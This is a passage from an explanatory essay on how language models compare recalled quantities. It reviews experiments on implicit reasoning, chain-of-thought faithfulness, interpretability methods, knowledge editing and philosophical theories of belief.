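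Next they gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. Computer Science scored 0, Communications 28 and Music 99. They trained the model on questions about whether one person's major was luckier than another's, using up to half of the people, and tested it on pairs from the other half. In one version, half of the training answers began with a hint that named both majors, such as "Communications; Music. No."

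The table gives results after training on questions about 50,000 people.

| Task | Guessing | No hints in training or test | Hints in training only | Hints in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| By how much is it luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The hints named the majors but didn't give their scores, so the model still had to work out which major was luckier without writing anything more. With a hint, it was almost always right. It failed only when it hadn't first written the majors down.

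The model also had access to the scores. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained it to give the score of one person's major, it was right 91.7% of the time without a hint. At that accuracy, both scores would be right in 84% of pairs, and guessing on the rest would bring comparison accuracy to about 92%, compared with 53.9% for direct comparison.

With hints, the remaining errors came mostly from recall. If the model recalls each value correctly with probability p and guesses correctly with probability g whenever either value is wrong, its accuracy should be

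p² + (1 − p²)g

In one test with birth months, p was 78.1% and g was 8.3%, which predicts 64.2%. The model scored 61.5%.

A larger experiment used five million people and a network about 5.5 times the size. According to the paper, ranking majors barely beat guessing even with 2.5 million training samples, but in its table the two versions of the model improved from 51.4% and 52.9% after training on questions about 50,000 people to 69.7% and 73.0% after training on 2.5 million. Only the task of subtracting the scores stayed near chance, at 1.2% and 3.8%. The models were therefore learning to compare without first writing out the values, though very slowly. With hints, they reached about 95%.

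*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) likewise concludes that models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, given a great deal of training data. The small transformer that Wang and colleagues trained on invented entities also learned to compare them. Network design may matter too. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that networks that pass their input through the same layers several times learn to combine stored facts from fewer examples.

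Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 on the birth dates of people with Wikipedia biographies, choosing people whose dates it could recall 99% of the time. When told to answer only yes or no, it was right on 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, but on 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that its training data contained fewer examples for the 1900–1910 group. But if births are spread evenly, two people in that group are on average three or four years apart, compared with about 17 years for the longer period. The 1900–1910 pairs were therefore also harder for any method that becomes less accurate when values are close.

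### Newer models without written reasoning

As of October 2026, much larger models still had trouble combining facts from memory. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" with reasoning switched off. They used only questions for which the model had answered each separate fact correctly. On questions combining two facts, the models were right 37% to 64% of the time from memory, but 100% of the time when the prompt supplied the facts under invented names.

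For these questions, the model has to identify the director before it can recall a birth year, whereas it can recall two rivers' lengths at the same time. Comparisons may therefore be easier, although the model also has to compare the two values. The percentages don't apply to comparisons either, because a guess picks the longer of two rivers half the time but almost never gives the right birth year.

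Facts learned through brief training may be especially hard to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B failed to combine two invented facts learned in additional training, but could succeed when one fact was real. An experiment with invented rivers might therefore underestimate how well a model compares real ones.

A small model may answer incorrectly even when the prompt supplies the facts it needs. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested base models with up to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked a question that required combining two of these statements. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the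 prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. An evaluator testing a small base model should therefore check that it can compare supplied values before attributing its errors to poor recall.

### Thinking in the Qwen3 models

Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparisons with the three Qwen3 models and let the models reason freely for up to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. Agreement with the values the models had stated separately, without reasoning, rose by almost the same amount but stayed well short of 100%.

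Reasoning also made the effects of name order, fame and word association negligible for the two larger models in the balanced subset. For Qwen3-1.7B, the effect of name order weakened but remained strong, and the effects of the other two cues were little changed.

The parallel rise in accuracy and agreement says something about where the improvement occurred. Let n be numerical accuracy, r the share of right answers on pairs whose stated values are in the right order, and w the share of right answers on pairs whose stated values are in the wrong order. Then

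accuracy = nr + (1 − n)w

agreement = nr + (1 − n)(1 − w)

Reasoning about the comparison doesn't change the separately stated values, so n stays the same and

rise in agreement − rise in accuracy = −2(1 − n) × (change in w)

If the two rises are equal, w hasn't changed, and all of the net improvement came from pairs whose stated values were already in the right order.

Lehmann and colleagues explain the parallel rise by saying that thinking mainly changes which signal a model follows, not the quality of the signals. But a model that simply followed its stated values more often would also follow the wrong ones, so w would fall and agreement would rise more than accuracy. If the model instead recalled better values while reasoning, w would rise, and accuracy would rise more than agreement. Both changes may have happened, with their opposite effects cancelling out.

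The sizes of the two rises are uncertain. In the team's four-way classification of answers, the share matching the stated values rose by about 11 points, more than the 5 to 9 points reported for agreement. If the 11-point figure is closer to the truth, w probably fell.

The 1,024-token limit explains little of the remaining disagreement. The team failed to extract an answer in only 1.1% to 1.6% of cases, and again excluded them. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that a model that retrieves two numbers and compares them should reach nearly 100% agreement, but noisy recall would keep it below that.

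### Breaking down the remaining disagreement

Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the models' reasoning and described several patterns but did not count how often each occurred. In some cases, the values in the reasoning differed from those the model gave when asked for each value separately. In others, the model seemed to choose an answer before retrieving any numbers. Sometimes it skipped the reasoning or argued from a heuristic.

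To count such cases, an evaluator can record for each transcript which separately stated value is larger, which of the last values written in the reasoning is larger, and the final answer. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 transcripts state two different values.

| Order of the written values | Answer follows them | Answer contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the separate values | 700 | 35 |
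| Opposite to the separate values | 150 | 15 |

The answer disagrees with the separate values in 185 of these transcripts. In 150 of them, the written values had a different order from the separate ones, and in 35 the model didn't follow the values it had just written. In another 15 transcripts, both happened, so the answer agrees with the separate values only by accident. If 30 of the other 100 transcripts also disagree, total agreement is 78.5%. Yet where the model wrote down two values, its answer followed them 94% of the time.

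Lehmann and colleagues print three transcripts that show how this works. The first and last come from Qwen3-32B and the middle one from Qwen3-8B. Each cell lists the values in the same order as the names.

| Question | Stated alone | Written in the reasoning | True values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is lower, Mount Davis or Grand Colombier? | 2,160 m; 1,686 m | 1,482 m; 1,547 m | 979 m; 1,534 m | Mount Davis |
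| Which pepper is milder, Dragon's Breath or Trinidad Scorpion Butch T? | 1.0 million; 1.4 million | 2.5 million; 1.4 million | 2.48 million; 1.46 million | Butch T |
| Which is shorter, the Breg or the Krka? | 120 km; 76 km | 30 km; 70 km | 49 km; 73 km | The Breg |

All three answers are correct and agree with the written values, but contradict the separately stated ones. They therefore belong with the 150 transcripts in the invented example, and none of them is a failure to compare the values.

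The transcripts differ in when the model first chooses between the two items. For the peppers, it gives 2.5 million for Dragon's Breath before saying which is hotter, and that number alone reverses the order. For the rivers, it says the Krka is a bit longer before giving any lengths. The mountains are a mixed case. The model gives the height of Mount Davis, says it thinks Grand Colombier is higher, and then gives a height for Grand Colombier that is consistent with that choice.

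### Whether the answer came first

An early answer can affect both kinds of disagreement in the table. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* pushed small models towards a wrong answer by altering their internal states. Some of the resulting explanations supported the wrong answer with false facts, which in a river comparison would look like a change in recall. Others stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow, which would look like a mistake in comparing.

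The position of the first verdict in the text only roughly shows when a model settled on its answer, since it can do so before writing one. A better measure is to cut the reasoning off before the first value and make the model answer immediately. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this at many points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU exam questions, which mostly require recall, the forced answers were highly accurate from the start. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, they began near chance and improved gradually. Comparisons of well-known rivers may be more like the MMLU questions.

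An early forced answer doesn't prove that the model has committed to it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that an answer decoded from a model's internal states early in its reasoning may change in later steps. It treats a model as committed only once the answer it gives when asked is correct and stays correct at every later point. For river comparisons, the evaluator can cut each transcript after every sentence, force an answer at each cut, and find the point from which the answer no longer changes. If that point comes before the first value, the model probably settled on its answer before it stated either value.

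That still doesn't show that the model fitted the values to its answer, since the early answer and the written values might agree simply because both are right. The evaluator therefore needs a control, such as a second set of separately stated values obtained with another wording. Suppose the written values reverse the original order in 150 transcripts and match the early answer in 105 of them, or 70%. If the second set matches the early answer in only 55% of the pairs where it reverses the original order, reversals in the written values favour the early answer more often than reversals in fresh recall do.

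Even then, the question may have changed which values the model recalled, as with the altered facts Arcuschin and colleagues found. Knowing how confident the model was before it reasoned also helps. Wan and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's reasoning was more likely to support its direct answer when the model was confident in that answer, and that high-confidence errors were hard to correct.

### What an improvement shows about direct answers

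If a model answers more accurately after writing down two values, it can evidently use them. To check whether the final answer depends on them, an evaluator can swap the two numbers in the transcript and let the model finish.

A model may follow written values even when it doesn't need them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. On a task about anachronisms, reasoning had added little to most models' accuracy, but substituting misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers.

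The improvement may also come from better recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models can access 10% to 20% of facts only through thinking, even though each question asks for a single fact. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, whatever the tokens contain, and writing related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Inventing facts while thinking makes a wrong final answer more likely. The transcript about the Breg carries that risk because it places this German river in Croatia.

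In all three transcripts above, the values that reversed the order were closer to the truth than the ones the model had stated alone. Three chosen examples can't show how common this is, but Lehmann and colleagues could have measured it by also letting the models reason when asked for a single value. Better recall could explain part or all of the gain in comparisons if reasoning made those values much more accurate, but if it made them no more accurate, the gain would have to come from using them better.

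Answers given after stating both values don't show how a model answers directly. The GPT-2 model of Allen-Zhu and Li compared majors with 99.6% accuracy when it wrote them down and 55.0% when it didn't, so its accuracy with writing was almost no guide to its direct answers. Similar accuracy both ways is also ambiguous. If a current model scores 95% both ways, it may compare recalled values without writing them, or it may have a stored ordering that it then supports with numbers. To find out whether direct answers depend on recalled values, an evaluator has to study the direct answers, especially on pairs where the values the model consistently recalls imply the wrong order.

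## What failures reveal about the process, and evidence from inside the model

If a model consistently recalls the lengths of two rivers in the wrong order, the recall-then-compare account predicts that the model will also compare the rivers wrongly. Most other checks are worse than this one at distinguishing the four accounts. The table gives each account's predictions for answers without written reasoning, using fame as the example of a shortcut. A dagger marks a prediction shared by at least one other account in the same row.

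| Check | Recall-then-compare | Stored ordering | Fame | Memorized comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swap | Same entity † | Same entity † | Same entity † | May change if the text used only one order |
| Opposite question direction | Other entity † | Other entity † | Other entity † | May fail if the text used only one direction |
| Cycles | Few, among close values † | Few, among close ranks † | Few, among equally famous entities † | Possible at any distance |
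| Larger true gap | More accurate † | More accurate † | More accurate if fame tracks the attribute † | No regular effect |
| Smaller entity is more famous, same gap | No effect † | No effect † | Usually wrong | No effect † |
| Recalled values in the wrong order | Wrong † | Wrong if the model derived the values from the ordering † | Depends on fame | Usually right |
| Model writes both values first | Little change unless recall improves | May switch to the written values † | May switch to the written values † | May switch to the written values † |
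| One stored value changes | Answers change where the new value alters the order | No change † | No change † | No change † |

In the first four rows, three accounts predict the same result, so any of the three could describe a model that passes those checks. The last row is the only one where recall-then-compare makes a clear prediction that no other account shares.

If a model has memorized comparisons, it should be more accurate on pairs that its training text compares directly. The transformer in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* was trained only on neighbouring pairs, but it showed no clear advantage on them. For a large model, an evaluator could compare accuracy on often-compared pairs, such as the Danube and the Rhine, with accuracy on less often compared pairs that are similarly well known and have a similar gap in value.

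Distance effects don't show whether a model compares items using a stored ordering or recalled values. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked language models about familiar rankings, such as countries by population, and new ones, such as people by height, for which the prompt compared only neighbouring pairs. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between the two items in familiar rankings and fell with it in new ones. The researchers conclude that the models use ranks learned in training for familiar comparisons and work through new ones step by step.

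The result for familiar rankings counts against one use of memorized comparisons, in which a model compares the Nile with the Rhine through a chain of rivers ranked between them. A longer chain would give the model more chances to make a mistake. But noisy recall of populations would also make countries easier to compare when they are far apart in rank, even if the model stored no ranks. Conversely, Singh's small networks had no values to recall, and their confidence still grew with distance in rank, even when all their answers were right.

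### Two processes with the same error rate

A single inconsistency rate can't identify how a model makes comparisons, because very different processes can produce the same rate. For example, two invented models both state river lengths that are correct when averaged over many replies. The first always recalls two lengths and compares them, but each recalled length has a log standard deviation of 0.15. The second recalls every length exactly but compares them only when both rivers are well known, which is true of half the pairs. In the other half, it names the more famous river.

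Suppose that a third of the pairs have a length ratio of 1.1, a third 1.2 and a third 2, and that the more famous river is longer in 66% of pairs at each ratio. The table shows how often each model's comparisons contradict its average stated lengths.

| Pairs | Noisy comparer | Exact recall mixed with fame |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 17% |
| Length ratio 1.1 | 33% | 17% |
| Length ratio 1.2 | 20% | 17% |
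| Length ratio 2 | 0% | 17% |
| More famous river is longer | 17% | 0% |
| More famous river is shorter | 17% | 50% |
| Both rivers well known | 17% | 0% |
| At least one river obscure | 17% | 34% |

Repeating the questions also distinguishes the two models. If the first model recalls the lengths afresh each time, its answer will change on about 25% of pairs, while the second will repeat its mistakes.

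The difference would be less clear in real models. Fame is usually a better guide to length when the gap is large, so the second model's errors would also be concentrated in close pairs. The first model would probably recall obscure rivers less precisely, so it would also make more errors on them. It is therefore most useful to compare pairs in which the longer river is more famous with pairs in which the shorter one is, keeping the length gap and the rivers' fame similar. The first model's error rate would differ between these two groups only if the comparison question itself led it to recall famous rivers as longer than it normally does.

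*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* shows that two simple cues predict models' preferences between nearly equal quantities, even though the errors on these comparisons had looked like noise.

### A small network that recalls and compares

The network that Wang and colleagues trained on invented entities is still the clearest case of a model recalling values and then comparing them. The team used two methods to find out how the network made comparisons.

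The first, called the logit lens, takes an internal state from some layer and passes it through the network's output step, as if it came from the last layer. If the state at an entity's position gives a high score to that entity's value, the network has probably retrieved the value by that layer. The second method, causal tracing, tests whether a state affects the answer:

1. Run the network on a question and record its internal states.
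2. Replace one word in the question, such as the first entity, so that the answer changes, and record the states again.
3. Run the original question once more, but replace one state with the corresponding state from the second run.
4. Repeat this for many questions and calculate how often the answer changes.

The network had retrieved both values by layer 5 of 8 and compared them in the layers above. Because both values came from the same lower layers, it could also compare entities that had never appeared in a training comparison. It failed on unfamiliar combinations in another task, which required finding a person's wife and then her birth year. The second fact had to come from the upper layers, and nothing in training would have caused the network to store a fact there unless the training questions had used that fact as the second step.

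In a harder version, the team removed some entities' values from the training data and gave only comparisons between those entities and others. The network still compared two entities whose values had been removed with 99.3% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing. Its internal states contained most of the missing values, which it had inferred from the comparisons. A model can therefore learn approximate or even exact values from text that states only which of two things is larger, so the distinction between a stored ordering and stored values isn't always clear.

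It's unclear how far this applies to models trained on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues' main comparison experiment used about seven training comparisons for every stated value, and few rivers are likely to be compared that often in ordinary text. The network also learned the method only after very long training, a pattern called grokking.

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks can apply a method learned this way to new facts. They used the two-step task and a type of network that applies the same layers repeatedly, then added 2,000 facts through further training. The networks could often use a new fact in the first step. When the second step needed a new fact, the networks found the intermediate entity but couldn't complete the answer without much more training or data.

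This is less worrying for comparisons, because both lookups resemble the first step in that neither depends on the other's result. He and colleagues didn't test comparisons, though, so we don't know whether a network can immediately compare newly learned values.

One of their networks became accurate on held-out questions after long training, but the intermediate entity didn't appear in its internal states when it answered. It apparently used a different method from the other networks with similar accuracy, and it failed to combine new facts with old ones. Success on unseen pairs in a behavioral test is therefore not enough to establish that a model retrieves and compares values.

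### Directions that carry a value

In a pretrained model, researchers don't know in advance where a value is stored, so they have to search for it. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, did this for properties such as birth year and population, mainly in Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023:

1. Ask the model for the property of 1,000 well-known entities and record the values it states.
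2. Record the internal state at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the layers.
3. Find the directions in these states that vary most closely with the stated values, using a method called partial least squares regression.
4. Take 100 other entities, shift their states along one direction by varying amounts, and record the values the model now states.

Seven directions in the model's internal states together explained 91% of the variation in stated birth years. Shifting the states by increasing amounts raised the stated birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and then 1968. The average rank correlation between the size of the shift and the stated value was 0.84 for birth year and 0.65 for population.

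A rank correlation measures only whether larger shifts produce larger values. For the German town of Zittau, the correlation was 0.98, but the first small shift raised the stated population from 40,000 to 10 million. Larger shifts produced 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, which probably appeared in the model's training data as the populations of China and the world. Steering a value to a chosen number, such as 60,000, would be much harder.

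Shifting an entity along the birth-year direction also changed its stated death year, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people who are born later usually die later. But across all combinations of properties, the correlation averaged 0.58 for untargeted properties and 0.85 for targeted ones. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions may encode a general range from small to large. In contrast, Singh found nearly perpendicular directions for digits, months and size words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, though he didn't test whether shifts along them changed any answers.

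A direction fitted to population may also reflect fame, because larger cities tend to be more famous. This matters little if the aim is to change a stated population, but in a comparison, making a city seem more famous could change the answer even if the model never uses its population.

### Shifting a value inside a comparison question

Heinzerling and Inui left open whether comparisons depend on these directions. El-Shangiti and colleagues tested this later in 2024 with yes-or-no questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They kept entities whose values the model had stated correctly, recorded the internal states at the two names in the comparison question, and fitted directions in those states to the values. In Llama3-8B, five directions explained over 80% of the variation in birth year, death year and latitude. The values were therefore available inside the model while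 it processed the comparison, even though it had not been asked for them.

The team then added a multiple of the main direction to the state of the second entity and calculated

effect of the shift = (number of answers that changed) / (number of questions)

The shift changed clearly more answers about birth and death years than a shift in a random direction did. For latitude, the difference was small, and Llama3-8B had already compared latitudes at about chance level. Shifting birth years also changed the answers of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

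The shift had an effect only in roughly the first half of the layers. This fits *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), which found that two models finish computing an entity's attributes in the early to middle layers. Changing the entity's state after that may have no effect because the model has already passed the value on.

El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the models first extract the values and then use them to answer. Their measure supports only a weaker conclusion, because it counts any change of answer, even one in the wrong direction. If Messi's birth year moves later, a No to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" may become a Yes, but a Yes should never become a No. A shift that only made the model more likely to say Yes would also change many answers, and a shift in a random direction might not have that effect.

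Asking the opposite question would help, because the same shift should make Yes more likely for "born before" and less likely for "born after". In the four-question design, the shift should change the evidence d but not the yes-bias k. The evaluator should also shift the first entity, which should have the opposite effect from shifting the second.

### Changing one stored value

The decisive experiment is to change the value a model has stored for one entity and see whether its comparisons change to match. Suppose a model gives the Rhine's length as 1,230 km, and an evaluator changes this to 2,000 km without changing anything else. If the model compares recalled lengths, its answers should change only when it compares the Rhine with rivers whose recalled lengths are between those two values.

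| River compared with the Rhine | Length | Longer river before | Longer river after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbe | 1,094 km | Rhine | Rhine |
| Dniester | 1,362 km | Dniester | Rhine |
| Don | 1,870 km | Don | Rhine |
| Danube | 2,850 km | Danube | Danube |

Changing the Rhine's length to 1,600 km instead should affect the comparison with the Dniester but not the one with the Don. A model that relies on the rivers' fame, a stored ordering or memorized comparisons should give the same answers as before in all these cases.

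Knowledge editing seems the obvious way to do this. It changes a trained model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, came fairly close to the experiment when they tested whether edited facts carried over to several kinds of question, including comparisons such as which of two ice hockey teams had won more Stanley Cups. The Chicago Blackhawks had won six and the Pittsburgh Penguins five, and the edit swapped these facts.

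The team tested Tülu models from 2023 with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. They put the new facts in the prompt, trained the model further on them, or used MEMIT, a method that finds the layers where a fact seems to be stored and rewrites their weights. The table shows how often the answer to a comparison question changed from the original to the new one, counting only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

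| Method | Reasoning written out? | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | No | 41.4% | 51.6% | 74.9% |
| Facts in the prompt | Yes | 54.0% | 66.3% | 84.9% |
| Further training | No | 14.1% | 19.1% | 12.9% |
| Further training | Yes | 51.0% | 30.8% | 24.9% |
| MEMIT | No | 34.4% | 41.5% | Not tested |
| MEMIT | Yes | 3.6% | 18.7% | Not tested |

MEMIT badly damaged the models, although it appears to work better than further training when they answer directly. Before the edits, 74% of the 7-billion-parameter model's written reasoning on comparison questions was coherent, and afterwards less than 1% was. A damaged model that chose between two teams at random would switch to the new answer half the time, so a rate of 34% or 41% may have nothing to do with the edited facts. The 7-billion-parameter model's direct answers also cover only about 128 questions, because it answered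 most of the others incorrectly before the edit.

Further training did less damage, and it usually made the new statements more probable than the old ones. But when the models reasoned in writing, the facts they gave rarely matched the edits. Hua and colleagues split the probability of the new answer into two parts:

P(new answer) = P(recalling the new facts) × P(new answer, given the new facts)

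If a model recalls the new facts 20% of the time and then compares them correctly 90% of the time, it gives the new answer in only 18% of cases, even though it always compares what it recalls. The low rates after further training may therefore come from poor recall, in which case they are weak evidence about how the models compare facts.

Newer editing methods don't remove this problem. *RippleEdits* tests whether an edit carries over to related facts, including facts that follow logically from the edited one. *SUIT* (2025) reports that after 100 edits to facts about well-known entities, its method, also called SUIT, got 25.7% of these logically implied facts right, compared with 21.0% for AlphaEdit, another recent method, and 18.8% for MEMIT. These weren't comparison questions, but the results suggest that an edit can change the answer to one question without changing what the model uses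 to answer others. Before testing any comparisons, an evaluator should therefore check that the model gives the new length when asked in several wordings that the edit didn't use.

Shifting internal states avoids some of these difficulties, because the evaluator can apply the same change to both kinds of question. Combining the methods of Heinzerling and Inui with those of El-Shangiti and colleagues gives this procedure:

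1. Fit a direction to the lengths that the model states for many rivers.
2. Shift the Rhine's state along it until the model gives the length as about 2,000 km.
3. Apply the same shift to the Rhine in comparison questions, using both name orders and both question directions.
4. Check whether the answers change for the rivers between 1,230 and 2,000 km and stay the same for the rest.
5. Repeat the test with random directions and with a direction fitted to fame.

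The second step may need some trial and error, given the jumps in Zittau's population. The evaluator could also exchange states between questions, as the experiment on lengths and units did. This would mean finding the part of the state that carries a river's length, replacing that part of the Rhine's state with the Don's, and leaving the rest unchanged. The evaluator would not need to choose the size of the shift, but the exchanged part could still carry the Don's fame or its place in a stored ordering.

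Which answers change is more informative than how many change. If the model now gives the Rhine's length as 2,000 km in several wordings but still names the Dniester as the longer river, its comparison probably doesn't use that length. If it names the Rhine as longer than even the Danube, the shift has probably changed something broader than the length, such as a general tendency to treat the Rhine as large.

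## Which answer counts as the model's belief

Suppose a model picks river A over river B when asked which is longer, whichever river the question lists first, and picks B when asked which is shorter. When asked for each river's length separately, in several wordings, it gives about 300 km for A and 400 km for B. Random variation and position bias can't explain the conflict, because both answers are stable. It is less clear what, if anything, the model believes about which river is longer.

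An evaluator has to decide what the model believes before calling the answer "A" deceptive, because deceiving someone means knowingly misleading them, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

### Four positions

One argument for treating the recalled values as the model's belief is that they contain more information than the comparisons. Two lengths determine which river is longer, by how much, and where each stands relative to any other river of known length. In the experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, the recalled values were also more accurate than the comparisons, and some philosophers use accuracy to decide what a subject believes. Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of someone's beliefs unless we assume that most of them are true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards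 that a model's internal representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use in producing the output.

But Davidson's principle concerns a subject's beliefs as a whole, so it allows for errors about particular rivers. It could also favour different answers for different attributes, since the models that Attia and Chudziak tested were better at ordering parties than at placing them. Accuracy can also have sources other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein describe classifiers that used a model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy. Their accuracy fell to 40–60% when the test included negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

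The case for the comparison is that it answers our question directly. The model answered that A is longer, while the two lengths it gave imply otherwise only through an inference it may not have made. But a belief affects more than the answer to one question. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. That person will tend to say so, look there when they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, and be surprised if the fridge is empty. Likewise, a model that believed A was longer should also give A the greater length, which this model doesn't do.

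A third position is that the model's belief is whichever answer better predicts the rest of its behavior. Smolin and Wilder tested a version of this idea on nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social-science experiment would have the higher average result. Each task had 500 cases, and for each case 16 separate prompts asked for probability judgments or for decisions, such as whether to accept a bet.

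The researchers assumed that a single hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula was

log-odds of Yes = α_j + β_j × ln(z / (1 − z)), with β_j above 0

They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The weaker models were much less predictable. Some also required a higher probability to place a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently.

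These results support attributing beliefs to capable models, but they don't settle which answer about the rivers counts as the model's belief. All 16 prompts gave the model the same description and asked about the same event, so they were more alike than a question comparing two rivers and separate questions about each river's length. With an average of 90%, answers could also still conflict on individual cases. To choose between the two answers about the rivers, an evaluator would have to measure prediction on the pairs where they conflict.

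The last position is that the model has no belief here, because beliefs must cohere. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Davidson and David Lewis thought having beliefs at all requires some coherence. In their example, a model has very different degrees of belief in "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", and we wouldn't know what to say it believed.

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) tested coherence in models with about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5% of the time in one dataset and 25.8% in another. When they correctly judged a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", they were right about a consequence, such as "A viper has a brain", 85.6% of the time. But when they rejected the consequence, they rejected the original statement only 16.5%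 of the time.

Hase and colleagues concluded that these models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent, but kept the word "belief" because such qualities come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein also treat coherence as a matter of degree, and point out that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. So one conflict about two rivers can't show that a model has no beliefs. It might show that the model has no belief about this pair, but this model doesn't hesitate or change its answer, as a subject with no opinion should.

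### Information available for one task and not another

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to explain cases like this, we need to know which tasks each piece of information is available for, as well as what someone believes. A phone book sorted by name and one sorted by number contain the same listings, but only the second quickly shows who has a given number. Human memory can work the same way. In their example, Jack can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't produce her name when asked who lives there.

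Information available for different tasks can also conflict. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from police lineups, but who helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless face. If we called her undecided, we would expect her to hesitate. If we said that she believes both descriptions, we couldn't distinguish her from a second witness who picks beardless men and helps to draw bearded ones. Elga and Rayo instead use an access table, which lists the information available for each task. For the model, it might look like this:

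| Task | Information available |
|---|---|
| State the length of one river | A is about 300 km long and B about 400 km |
| Name the longer or shorter river | A is longer than B |
| Plan a trip along one of them | Not yet tested |

Elga and Rayo would ascribe a belief to a subject only if the table predicts enough of the behavior that people associate with that belief. They reject the rule that a subject believes whatever is available for at least one task. If half of the model's behavior fits "A is longer" and half fits "B is longer", neither ascription is appropriate, but the table still predicts what the model will do. When the conflict is stable, the table is more useful than picking one answer as the real belief.

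An access table can fit any behavior if its rows are narrow enough, so Elga and Rayo require rows broad enough to give a systematic description. If a model always names the river mentioned first, its table would need a separate row for every order of every pair, and a single position bias explains the answers better.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* objects that limited access to information doesn't require divided beliefs. It discusses a machine imagined by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which receives two whole numbers. One component detects whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together they have enough information to determine whether the sum is odd or even. Without a third component to combine their results, the machine lacks the processing step it needs to act on that information, even though it has no conflicting beliefs.

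Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small network that could state two scores but barely compare them. It resembles the machine without its third component. Lacking that component would explain why a model's recalled lengths don't affect its comparison, but not why the model consistently names A. To do that, the model must also use a shortcut, such as A's fame, or a stored ordering that conflicts with the lengths.

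Rayo and Elga argue in a companion paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, that rationality often requires ordinary agents to follow trains of thought that make their state of mind more unified. Written reasoning had a partly similar effect on the Qwen3 models, whose comparisons then agreed more often with the values they stated separately.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

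People's choices between two things can also conflict with the values they give each one separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose a bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately.

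In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite pattern was rare. The table gives the results of all three experiments.

| Experiment | Students | Chose the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 173 | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 66 | 53.2% | 38.8% |
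| Real bets, selling prices | 14 | 57.1% | 29.8% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random errors could explain this. Suppose that students truly prefer the safer bet in a share p of cases, and that their choices contradict their true preference at a rate r and their prices at a rate s. Then

share choosing the safer bet = 1/2 + (p − 1/2)(1 − 2r)

share pricing the safer bet higher = 1/2 + (p − 1/2)(1 − 2s)

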